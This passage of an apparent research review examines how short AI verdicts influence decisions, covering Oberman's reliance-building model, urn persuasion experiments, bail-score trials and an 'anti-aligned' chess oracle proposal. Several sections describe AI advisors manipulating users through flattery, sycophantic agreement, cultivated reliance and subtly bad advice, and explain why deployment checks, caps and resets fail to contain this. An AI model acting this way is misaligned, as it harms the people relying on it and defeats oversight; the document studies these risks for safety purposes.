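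The same discount lowers accuracy when the AI is good. GPT-4o alone did better than the people it was helping, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the right amount of trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. However, the participants had whole conversations with the models, so they may weigh a bare verdict differently.

### Persuading a stubborn listener in stages

A judge who moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior is better off than a rational judge when she hears one report, but she loses some of that protection if the prosecutor can keep sending reports. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) considers such a judge when 25% of defendants are guilty and her threshold for conviction is 0.5. With one report, the prosecutor can get her to convict a third of defendants, compared with half for a rational judge.

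However, a report that proves a defendant innocent lowers this judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 25% to 12.5%. The prosecutor can then order more tests that are almost always accurate. Occasionally one of them wrongly indicates guilt, and after enough of these errors the judge convicts. This wouldn't work on a rational judge, who would have ruled out guilt after the first report. In general, an advisor gains nothing by splitting information into stages for a rational listener, because one report could produce the same beliefs.

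Unlike correlation neglect, stubbornness still limits how often the prosecutor can get a conviction. When a defendant is innocent, evidence can't on average raise the judge's belief in his guilt above the 25% she started with, so at most half of innocent defendants can reach her threshold. Even if she convicts everyone who is guilty, her conviction rate can't exceed 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%, however many reports she hears. Azrieli and Das don't show that the prosecutor can reach that rate.

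An advisor can exploit the same listener by choosing which truths to repeat. Suppose a company's prospects are equally likely to be good or bad, and an analyst wants an investor to think they are good. If they are bad, the analyst says so once, and the investor's probability of good prospects falls from 50% to 25%. If they are good, the analyst says so repeatedly until the investor is almost certain. Her probability of good prospects then averages about 62.5%, although every answer was true and the correct average is 50%. Repetition isn't always manipulative, since an advisor who shares her goals may have to repeat a true answer several times before she acts on it.

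### How reliance grows

These listeners all misjudge evidence but keep weighing it, whereas Oberman models someone who gradually stops. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and a year later follows every turn without being able to work out the route alone.

The model tracks the *compliance rate* ε, the share of decisions in which the person does what the advice says. In each round,

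what happens = (1 − ε) × what she would have done anyway + ε × what the message directs.

This is a mixture of probabilities, so if ε is 5%, no message can change the probability of any outcome in that round by more than 5 percentage points.

The second equation describes how the compliance rate changes:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth of reliance as less independence remains. The advisor's own messages can therefore raise the limit on one round's influence.

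Whether raising it pays depends on the advisor's reward. Oberman assumes that the advisor earns the user's approval in each round, and that users who already rely on it approve more, by α times ε. It can give its most helpful answer, or it can give one that builds reliance but earns c less approval now. If reliance doesn't fade, the first reliance-building message raises approval by αη in every later round. An advisor that values the next round's approval at γ times this round's gains αηγ/(1 − γ) in total, which exceeds the cost c when

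γ > c / (c + αη).

Below this patience threshold, the advisor's best policy is to always answer helpfully. Above it, the best policy is to build reliance until compliance reaches a certain rate, then answer helpfully from then on. That rate approaches 100% as γ approaches 1.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In the numerical example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task she values and an easy one she doesn't. Without the advisor, she always chooses the hard task, but the advisor's messages direct her to the easy one. The loss in each round therefore equals her compliance rate. With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the patience threshold is about 0.909, and the advisor's γ is 0.95.

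Now suppose her compliance rate returns to zero at the end of each session. By sending a reliance-building message in the first round, the advisor loses 0.1 in that round and gains 0.01 in each later round, discounted by γ. The gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the message is worth sending only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

The best policy for 16 rounds uses only one such message and raises the compliance rate to 1%, so the boundary between safe and dangerous is less sharp than it sounds. The same formulas give the following results for longer sessions.

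| Rounds per session | Reliance-building messages | Compliance rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

If the advisor's γ were 0.99 instead, it would stop only at about 90% when sessions have no limit.

### Why a check at deployment isn't enough

Oberman proves that a developer cannot usefully limit the eventual loss by certifying, before release, that users follow very little of the system's advice and that no message moves them by more than their compliance rate allows. Every message meets the second condition automatically, because the first equation guarantees that its effect is at most the current ε. But ε can rise from zero to 47%, as in the table. In this example, a patient enough advisor will eventually exceed any limit below 100% that the developer claims for the loss per round.

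The theorem applies to certificates that ignore how long the relationship will last and how patient the advisor is. A developer who knew both could calculate a limit, so the theorem doesn't imply that every deployment ends badly. Stricter checks on each message's effect wouldn't help, because in the model a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

### Caps and resets

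A *cap* keeps the compliance rate below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. The official could enforce a cap of 20% by drawing lots and consulting the system about only one project in five. In the example above, a cap of 20% would limit the loss to 20% per round. Oberman's general bound is much weaker. With a γ of 0.95, it gives no useful limit on the loss unless the cap is below 5%.

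A cap doesn't undo what the advisor has already brought about. Suppose a shopkeeper follows 5% of an advisor's recommendations, and following any one of them would close the shop for good. If the advisor makes one such recommendation a day, the shop has a 92% chance of closing within 50 days. A cap also leaves the advisor with a reason to build reliance on itself up to the permitted level.

A *reset* returns the compliance rate to a low level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round example, an advisor that wants approval gains nothing by building reliance. But a reset deters only that kind of advisor. An advisor with another motive could send a reliance-building message in every round, and the compliance rate would reach 13% by the fifteenth, or 77% if each message were ten times as effective. Like a cap, a reset can't reverse decisions that people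 have already carried out.

A person is also harder to reset than a machine, because clearing an AI's memory after each question leaves the user's habits in place. To get the effect in the model, the official might need to take a long break from the system or hand over to a colleague. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap blocks helpful advice along with harmful advice, and a reset loses the benefits of continuity.

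### Whether a bare "yes" can build reliance

Oberman's example needs only three messages, but one of them has to build reliance. He describes such messages as engaging or flattering, and a single-word answer leaves little room for flattery. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in their persuasive conversations.

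A system limited to one-word answers can still gain the official's trust by agreeing with her. Suppose she is right about 80% of projects, tells the system what she intends to do, and asks whether she is right. If she judges the system by how often it agrees with her, one that always says "yes" looks perfect, while one that is always correct looks worse because it agrees only 80% of the time. The constant "yes" is also an extreme case of overlapping evidence, since it only repeats her own opinion. If she mistakes it for an independent opinion as reliable as her own, she becomes 94% sure instead of 80%. After a hundred such answers, she may trust the system enough to follow a "no" on the one project that matters to the contractor.

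The patience threshold depends on the ratio of c to αη, and a one-word format could lower both. If a bare "yes" built reliance a tenth as fast as a flattering message, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.909 to 0.990, and an advisor with a γ of 0.95 would never try. But people often like to hear that they are right, so agreeing might cost the advisor no approval at all. The threshold would then be zero, and even a slow increase in reliance would be worth having. (An advisor that earns nothing from approval, such as the counterfactual oracle, has no such incentive.)

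The evidence that agreement builds reliance is indirect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a study by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback on an AI's performance fell back on rules of thumb and relied on it too much or too little. Trusting an advisor that agrees with you would be an easy rule of thumb to adopt.

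Jones and colleagues tested how reliance changes over five rounds of advice on questions about science, logic and probability. People who learned the correct answer after each round ended up following 67% of the advice from an AI that had always been right and 21% of the advice from one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas in Oberman's example it builds up from a low level. Five rounds are too few to rule out slow growth over months, but the result suggests that a new user's compliance rate may be well above zero before the advisor has done anything to raise it.

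The official can make agreeing with her less useful to the advisor. She can write down her own decision before she asks and keep it out of the question, so that an advisor that doesn't already know her opinion has to guess it in order to agree. Later, she can compare her decision and the advisor's answer with how the project turned out.

### What Oberman's model leaves out

In the model, reliance depends on how strongly messages cultivate it, not on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose this as a worst case, but the experiments with feedback show that people rely less on bad advice when they can see the results. The model also leaves out people who use advice without following it, such as a driver who is told to take an odd route, infers traffic ahead, and picks a third road.

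A single compliance rate covers every domain, although someone may trust an assistant about roads and ignore it about medicine. The exact stopping points hold only if reliance doesn't fade. If reliance fades at 1% per round and each message adds at most 1% of the remaining independence, a compliance rate that starts below 50% can't rise above it.

The result that more compliance always leaves the person with less power holds only if the format lets the advisor recommend any action the person might take. "Approve" and "reject" are enough for the official, but two answers wouldn't be enough for a technician who can replace any of eight parts. If an advisor can recommend only one of two actions and wants the other, a more compliant person is worse for the advisor.

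The model doesn't cover two kinds of harm. Advice can change what a person wants, which would change the standard for measuring her loss. Her skill can also fade while she relies on the advisor, even if the advisor isn't trying to influence her. Neither a cap on compliance nor a reset would restore that skill.

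## Controlled experiments with restricted messages and bare verdicts

In theory, a judge convicts as soon as hearing "guilty" brings her to even odds. Economists have tested whether real people behave this way by paying them to play the advisor and the decision-maker, usually with colored balls in place of defendants. Quyen Nguyen, who ran one of the earliest experiments, explained why Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory is hard to test outside a laboratory. Outsiders can't observe what an advisor privately knows or which messages it could have sent, and they can't easily find out what either party wants. In a laboratory, the experimenters set all of this.

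### One red ball and two blue ones

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) assigned each of 384 students at New York University to be an advisor or a decision-maker. In each round, a ball was drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The decision-maker earned $2 for guessing its color correctly. The advisor earned $2 if the guess was red, whatever the ball's color. The decision-maker's prior for red was therefore one-third and her threshold was one-half, so by the p/T rule an advisor could get a rational decision-maker to guess red at most two-thirds of the time.

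The advisor first chose an answering rule, using two sliders, one for each ball color, to set how often the message would be "red", "blue" or blank. The decision-maker saw this rule. The advisor then learned the color of the ball and could secretly change the rule. The message came from the announced rule 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group, and both players knew the percentage. In half the groups, the advisor could send any message about any ball. In the other half, the software blocked false messages, so the advisor could hide the color by sending a blank but couldn't lie.

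Participants kept the same role for 25 paid rounds. In each round, they were matched with a random partner and learned the result. The figures below come from the last ten rounds, when participants had some practice.

An advisor who can lie and is fully committed faces the prosecutor's problem. The best rule is to send "red" for the red ball and for half of the blue ones. An advisor who can't lie can do just as well by sending a blank in those cases and "blue" in the rest. With 80% commitment, an advisor who can lie should announce a more honest rule to make up for the lies that the listener expects. With only 20% commitment, a rational listener ignores every message from an advisor who can lie. But if lying is impossible and commitment is weak, the listener should learn the ball's color, because an advisor who sees a red ball will say so and a blank will then imply blue.

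To measure how much the messages revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational listener would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the color.

| Messages drawn from the announced rule | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed | Lying blocked: predicted | Lying blocked: observed |
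|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, stronger commitment made messages more informative when advisors could lie and less informative when they couldn't. Fréchette and colleagues found that listeners also took the strength of commitment into account. When the advisor was fully bound to the announced rule, listeners guessed red about 40 percentage points more often after messages that favored red under that rule than after messages that didn't. When the rule applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points.

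The sizes of the effects are further from the predictions. In theory, blocking lies should make no difference under full commitment, but it more than doubled the correlation, from 0.34 to 0.77. Using people's actual guesses instead of a rational listener's gives 0.22 and 0.68, so the gap isn't an artifact of the measure.

Much of it comes from advisors acting as if they had no commitment, a mistake Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. With 80% commitment and lying allowed, 46% of the observed strategies were close to the theory's prediction. In another 30%, the advisor announced "red" for every ball, which gives a rational listener no reason to guess red. When the software blocked lies, the same mistake had the opposite effect. In 33% of strategies, the advisor announced "red" for every red ball and sent a blank for every blue one, which revealed the color.

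A ban on false statements protected people from these students even when the students controlled the rule, but an advisor who understood the game would use the blank strategically and bring the correlation down to 0.50. There is no reason to expect a capable AI system to share the students' mistake.

### How far people follow a one-bit answer

*Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (2022) reports a version closer to a yes-or-no format. Seventy people played with full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue", and advisors could lie. In theory, removing the blank message should change nothing, because advisors who can lie don't need it. But the share of advisors' strategies that were close to the most profitable ones rose from 44% to about 64%, perhaps because the task was simpler.

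The next table shows how often decision-makers guessed red, depending on the message and on what a correct calculation would have told them.

| Correct posterior for red | After "red" | After "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 38% |
| Below 50% | 21% | 5% |

A rational listener would guess red every time in the top row and never in the bottom one. Real listeners also guessed red more often in the top row, but the difference was much smaller. They also seem to have responded to the word itself, since they guessed red more often after "red" than after "blue" in both rows. Some of that difference may reflect stronger evidence behind the "red" messages. In the main experiment, the word still had a small effect after Fréchette and colleagues controlled for the posterior.

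These rates allow a rough estimate of the advisor's influence. Under the theory's best rule, two-thirds of the messages are "red". If people follow 62% of those and also guess red after 5% of the "blue" messages, they guess red 43% of the time instead of the predicted 67%. The 62% is an average over all convincing messages, so the rate at exactly even odds was probably lower. If the advisor said "red" about every ball, people would guess red about 21% of the time. The best rule therefore gains the advisor roughly 22 percentage points, a third of the gain the theory predicts.

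At even odds, disobedience costs the advisor $2 but costs the decision-maker nothing on average, which may be one reason it was so common. The decision-maker loses more with the useless advisor. If she guesses red 21% of the time when "red" means nothing, she gets about 7 fewer guesses right per 100 than if she always guessed blue, which costs her 14 cents a round.

Nearly half of the listeners (46%) always guessed as if they had a personal threshold, choosing red only above it, and 89% did so in more than four-fifths of their guesses. These thresholds varied widely. Only a quarter of listeners were within 5 percentage points of a rational threshold, while others demanded too much evidence or too little. When lying was allowed and the announced rule applied only 20% of the time, every listener who departed from the rational standard was too gullible.

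An advisor who can't tell strict listeners from lenient ones has to offer stronger evidence, as a prosecutor does with judges. Fréchette and colleagues estimated what each rule would earn against the listeners in the main experiment. Partial honesty would earn the most, followed by complete honesty and then saying "red" every time. The most profitable rule had a correlation of 0.60 rather than the predicted 0.50, so an advisor following it would say "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half. Listeners' irregular behavior therefore gave advisors a reason to be more truthful than the theory predicts.

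Another 72 people played a version in which a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents, while a correct guess of blue still paid $2. This raises the threshold for guessing red from 50% to 75%, so an advisor should send "red" for one blue ball in six instead of one in two. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the advice was by the gap between the average posterior for red when the ball was red and when it was blue. The gap should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase. Some advisors kept to a rule that would have persuaded a rational listener at the lower threshold but was too weak at the higher one.

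### Designs in which people complied more

In other experiments, listeners have behaved much more as the theory predicts. In Nguyen's experiment, the advisor put colored cards into colored envelopes on a screen, and the computer drew one envelope at random. The decision-maker saw the envelope's color and guessed the card's. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”*, reports that decision-makers made the best available guess more than 90% of the time. By comparison, people in the two-message urn game did so 57% of the time when the evidence favored red and 89% of the time when it favored blue.

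The display may account for part of the difference. Someone who can see that the red envelopes hold two red cards and one blue card can find the answer by counting, whereas people in the urn game got two sets of probabilities and had to do the arithmetic themselves. Nguyen's advisors also had less room for error, because they picked from a short menu of ready-made strategies. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in an earlier version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, note that many of these advisors chose well given how listeners behaved.

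The same version describes two other designs that simplify the task. Pak Hung Au and King King Li had advisors choose the listener's posteriors directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule, and still found behavior that the standard theory doesn't explain. Andis Aristidou, Giorgio Coricelli and Alexander Vostroknutov compared two ways of getting a decision-maker to act, offering money and choosing what information to provide. Advisors kept more of the gains when they used information.

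*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) also found strong support for the theory with a single advisor. Advisors chose noisy signals, and decision-makers followed them. When a second advisor with opposing interests could then add a public signal, the two together revealed more than a single advisor did.

If the display does explain the higher compliance, publishing the answering rule to protect decision-makers would also help the advisor. A clear display helps people avoid mistakes, but it also makes them follow a "guilty" that is only just strong enough, which brings the advisor closer to the p/T ceiling. This leaves the decision-maker no worse off, but it might harm the defendants.

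### Language models in the judge's seat

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could stand in for the listeners. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built persuasion games from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A fixed procedure presented each trial's evidence in three batches, either with the items most favorable to the prosecution first or in the reverse order. After each batch, a language model playing the court reported its belief and verdict.

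Their prompts told the models how to update their beliefs. After one batch, GPT-5 convicted at these rates:

| Updating rule in the prompt | Defense's best evidence first | Prosecution's best evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 22% | 87% |
| Move only part of the way from the prior | 2.5% | 26% |
| Weigh accuracy against a wish to keep the prior | 15% | 77% |
| Overreact to evidence | 40% | 88% |

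The columns can differ greatly without error, because the court has heard different evidence at that point. But for every model, the order also mattered in ways it shouldn't for a rational court, even when the prompt told the model to follow Bayes' rule. The results in the second row resemble those of the stubborn judge in the earlier calculations.

Larger models could follow these rules from a prompt alone, but smaller ones couldn't do so reliably. Training the smaller models against the exact formulas cut their error by 26.5% on settings outside their training range. To see whether this brought the simulation closer to real people, Cheng and colleagues used 56,623 historical cases to estimate how the judges in 446 court sessions had weighed evidence. With stronger models, prompts based on those estimates matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than prompts that only described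 a judge.

That is modest evidence that a simulated listener resembles a human one. The games used whole passages of testimony, so they provide little direct evidence about one-word answers and more about what a longer format adds. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to play the prosecution, some against rational courts only and others against a mixture of rational and biased ones. The second group shifted the court's beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than the first, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. Judging by sample cases, the second group had learned to stress causal links, answer objections before anyone raised them, and handle weak evidence with care. An advisor limited to "guilty" and "innocent" can't do any of this, but it could still exploit the order effect if it gave a series of answers and chose which came first.

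### "This is false", with and without a reason

Everyone in the urn experiments could see the advisor's rule, but people who ask an AI system whether a headline is true usually can't, and they have to decide how much to trust a bare verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much of a wrong verdict's influence depends on the reasons given with it.

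The experiment collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and the person could revise the rating. One group saw only the label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw "because" and an explanation. In both groups, some labels were right and some were wrong.

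Correct labels raised belief in true headlines and lowered belief in false ones, with or without an explanation. Wrong labels did the reverse. A bare wrong label raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true headlines by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. These figures seem to compare wrong labels with correct ones rather than with no label, so they include the lost benefit of a correct label as well as the harm done by a wrong one.

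By this measure, the bare label accounts for about 70% of the combined effect on both true and false headlines. Limiting the system's answer to one word would therefore have removed a little under a third of its misleading effect. The experiment doesn't involve an official with a known prior and threshold, and it measures ratings rather than decisions. Even so, it is direct evidence that people who don't know how an advisor chooses its answers will change their judgments substantially in response to a single word.

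Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. But the difference may arise simply because people's first guesses are usually better than chance, and an honest explanation leaves someone who is already right with little to change. If someone has rated a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by as many as three.

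The researchers checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. For false headlines, ratings were 0.35 points lower after deceptive explanations that failed this test than after those that passed it, probably because some readers noticed the faulty reasoning. For true headlines, there was no significant difference. Being able to check the reasons therefore protected people only when the headline was false and the explanation was badly argued.

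People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures resistance to tempting wrong answers, were no better protected from wrong labels, and neither were people who said they knew the subject. With deceptive explanations, those who claimed more knowledge believed false headlines slightly more. Trust in AI had a clearer effect. People who trusted it more were more easily misled by wrong labels given without an explanation, and adding an explanation didn't strengthen the effect of trust.

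The explanations came from GPT-3, a model several generations behind those of 2026, and the researchers picked the best of several attempts. A current model would not need this selection and would probably write more persuasive explanations, which could increase the share of influence that comes from explanations. The word "false" alone would be no more persuasive from a better model, unless people knew the model had improved and trusted it more.

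A verdict can also mislead people without the advisor intending it. *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which ChatGPT was good at flagging false political headlines but didn't consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones. Some of its fact-checks lowered trust in true headlines or raised belief in dubious ones. Measuring an advisor's accuracy therefore doesn't establish how it affects decisions.

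An AI system can ask questions instead of giving answers. Danry and colleagues cite earlier work in which a system turned its analysis into a question for the user. People then recognized flawed statements more often than when they read explanations from a system that was always correct. Questions can still steer people, and the researchers warn that misleading ones might plant false memories.

### What is missing from these experiments

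In the headline study, the researchers decided which labels would be wrong, so no advisor with a goal was choosing the headlines where a false label would help most. The advisors in the urn games did choose their answers strategically, but they were students who knew one fact that the listener didn't, and many of them misunderstood their own position. Neither setup resembles an AI system that knows far more than the official and picks its answers to serve a contractor.

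The stakes in the urn sessions were also low, since a wrong guess about a ball cost at most $2. People may check advice more carefully, or rely on it more heavily, when a building is at stake. The sessions lasted only about 100 minutes, and random pairing kept advisors from building a reputation. That was the right choice for testing a theory of single encounters, but it rules out the slow growth of reliance that Oberman describes. The players also learned the correct answer after every round, and this kind of feedback helped people resist bad advice in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. An official who approves a bridge may wait years for such feedback.

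### Chess with an advisor who may want you to lose

Chess programs could supply the missing kind of advisor. They play far better than any human, and researchers can use them to check afterwards how much a piece of advice helped or hurt. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a friendly chess oracle to help the player win and an "anti-aligned" one to make the player lose. The player gets one of them at random and knows the odds but not which one it is.

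They set the odds so that following every suggestion would be worse than ignoring them all. Suppose the opponents are evenly matched, and a player who always obeys the oracle wins 99% of games when it is friendly and none when it is hostile. If the oracle is friendly 40% of the time, a player who always obeys it wins about 40% of games, compared with 50% for a player who ignores it. To do better than 50%, the player has to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and the experiment would measure how well people can do that.

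A key result would be the chance of friendliness below which the player's best strategy is to stop listening to the oracle. Miller and colleagues say a threshold of 40% would be worse news for the safety of future oracles than one of 20%. To see whether the player is listening at all, they suggest having her choose a move before she hears the advice, then letting her play only that move or one the oracle proposed. How often she switches directly measures how much the advice changes her decisions.

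The proposal would also test answer formats. An oracle might name one move, name several, or add a justification, and the player might be allowed to ask questions. Comparing these formats would show whether longer answers help a friendly oracle more than a hostile one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes only about 5 bits. But most positions include at least one move that loses quickly, so the limit set by the worst action on the list gives almost no protection, and the player must rely mainly on her ability to recognize a blunder.

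A hostile oracle would have to get around that defense by suggesting moves that look good to a human but turn out badly several moves later, since an obvious blunder would reveal its hostility. That takes knowledge of people as well as of chess. Miller and colleagues cite a customized version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, that has had some success in predicting when human players will make a serious mistake.

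The strongest move can look bizarre even to a good player, who may reject it as a trap, so the friendly oracle may do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can understand. It can't just declare its good intentions, since a hostile oracle could send the same message. If players do best by following only advice they understand, a bare verdict would be a poor format for a trustworthy advisor, because it leaves out what the player needs to trust the advisor.

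Miller and colleagues planned to use programs as the first players, because training would take millions of games, and to bring in humans later. The opponent would learn without any information about the oracles, just as nature doesn't adapt when a scientist has an advisor. They also saw a flaw in using chess, where a player in a hopeless position has nothing to lose and will try any advice, so her choices don't show whether she trusts it. They suggested a version of Go in which the player tries to maximize her final score, so that bad advice can always lower it, or a task with no opponent, in which she picks the inputs to a mathematical function and receives its output as her payoff.

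The chess player has another advantage over the official, because a hostile oracle has to earn her trust in the same game it is trying to make her lose. It can do this by recommending strong moves early on, but those moves improve her position, and she may go on to win without further help. The official's projects are mostly separate. A hostile advisor could give sound advice about ten garden sheds with very little harm to its own aims, and that advice wouldn't make the eleventh project, a bridge, any safer.

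## Scores, grades and recommendations in actual use

Courts, review sites and rating agencies give short answers about real people and businesses every day. As with the humanities grants that ChatGPT flagged, researchers can measure the influence of these answers only by estimating what people would have decided without them. Two good ways to do this are to withhold the answer in randomly chosen cases and to find a point where the answer changes abruptly but the facts behind it hardly change.

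### Withholding a recommendation at random

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money (cash bail). Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on age and criminal history. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

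In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases would come with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from the trial. Judges who didn't see the PSA's recommendation still matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised the rate of agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

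An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for its 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The rates below come from these two sets of figures.

| Recommendation | Judges who didn't see it did the same | Judges who saw it did the same | Share of disagreement removed |
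|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Dane County: no cash bail | 85% | 89% | 23% |
| Utah: no cash bail | 20% | 28% | 10% |

The share of decisions that matched the recommendation ranged from 28% to 89%, but the recommendation changed only 3 to 8 decisions in 100. The last column is the closest measure to the compliance rate in Oberman's model, and by that measure judges followed the PSA between a tenth and a quarter of the time.

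Rates of agreement or override are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have decided without the advice. The NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes bail judges who overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one. Those figures alone don't show whether the algorithm changed any decisions.

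Judges in the trials saw the ratings and the criminal record behind them as well as the recommendation, so some of the effect may come from this extra information rather than from the recommendation itself.

### Whether the decisions improved

The number of people who had to post bail needlessly would be useful for judging whether the PSA helped, but nobody can observe it directly. Once a judge has required bail, nobody can see how the person would have behaved without it.

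Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to compare judges' total errors with and without the PSA, even though neither total is known. The two groups of cases contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If judges who see the PSA release two more of these people per 100 cases, they must also impose two fewer needless bail requirements. Researchers can therefore compare total errors by counting the released people who behaved well and those who missed court or committed a crime.

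The comparison found no significant improvement in accuracy. Letting the PSA decide alone would probably have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding in the judges' place also did worse than they did. In the bail system that NBER describes, by contrast, 90% of the judges who could overrule the algorithm did worse than it did. Whether higher compliance would help therefore depends on the advisor.

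*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the Dane County trial, also found that decisions changed without any detectable benefit. People with a new-crime rating of 5 avoided cash bail 45% of the time when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

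Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to post it. The judge's choice didn't change whether the other 95% misbehaved, so even a perfect forecast couldn't have prevented much crime.

In Utah, the PSA raised the share of people released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. Imai and colleagues don't give a single verdict on whether this was an improvement, because the more harm one thinks bail does, the better the decisions with the PSA look. They also point out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, while the judge needs to know how much bail would change that.

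### Half a star on Yelp

Yelp, a website where customers review businesses, rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.74 shows 3.5 stars, and one with 3.76 shows 4. The two are almost equally good, so if the second fills many more tables, the displayed rating is the likely reason. This method, called a *discontinuity design*, compares cases just on either side of a cut-off where the answer jumps. It gives the effect of the answer as long as nothing else that matters jumps there too.

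Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, estimated how star ratings affected restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often. Going from 3 stars to 3.5 raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%.

The effect seems to be smaller where customers already know what to expect. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* used the same rounding and found that an extra full star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. Ratings affected revenue only at independent restaurants, not at chains.

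In this case the three measures of influence apply to different parties. The change in decisions is the 19-point jump. The restaurant gains rather than Yelp, which gives the answer. Diners probably lose very little near the cut-off, since a restaurant averaging 3.76 is about as good as one averaging 3.74.

The jump doesn't show whether ratings help diners overall. In *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022) found that restaurants with low ratings were more likely to close. In their simulations, these closures eventually raised average quality by about 0.1 stars, which is a small benefit and is measured on Yelp's own scale.

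A restaurant just below a cut-off has a strong reason to manipulate its rating. If it has 100 reviews averaging 3.74, one more five-star review would raise the average to 3.752 and the displayed rating to 4 stars. If many owners arranged such reviews, restaurants just above the cut-off would differ from those just below it in more than their displayed rating, and comparing the two groups would no longer isolate the effect of the stars.

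### A recommendation without new information

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Kentucky has assessed defendants with algorithms since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. In early 2011, the system gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and court staff could tell the judge by phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants below 14 points, the start of the high-risk range. The points and risk levels stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

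Before the law, judges required no money in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend in high-risk cases.

Part of the increase might have come from judges who hadn't asked about the risk level before the law made them consider it. To address this, Albright first compared cases on either side of the 14-point line. Before the law, cases just below the line avoided money bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of the defendants had felony records. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The 6.2-point difference is an estimate of what the recommendation added.

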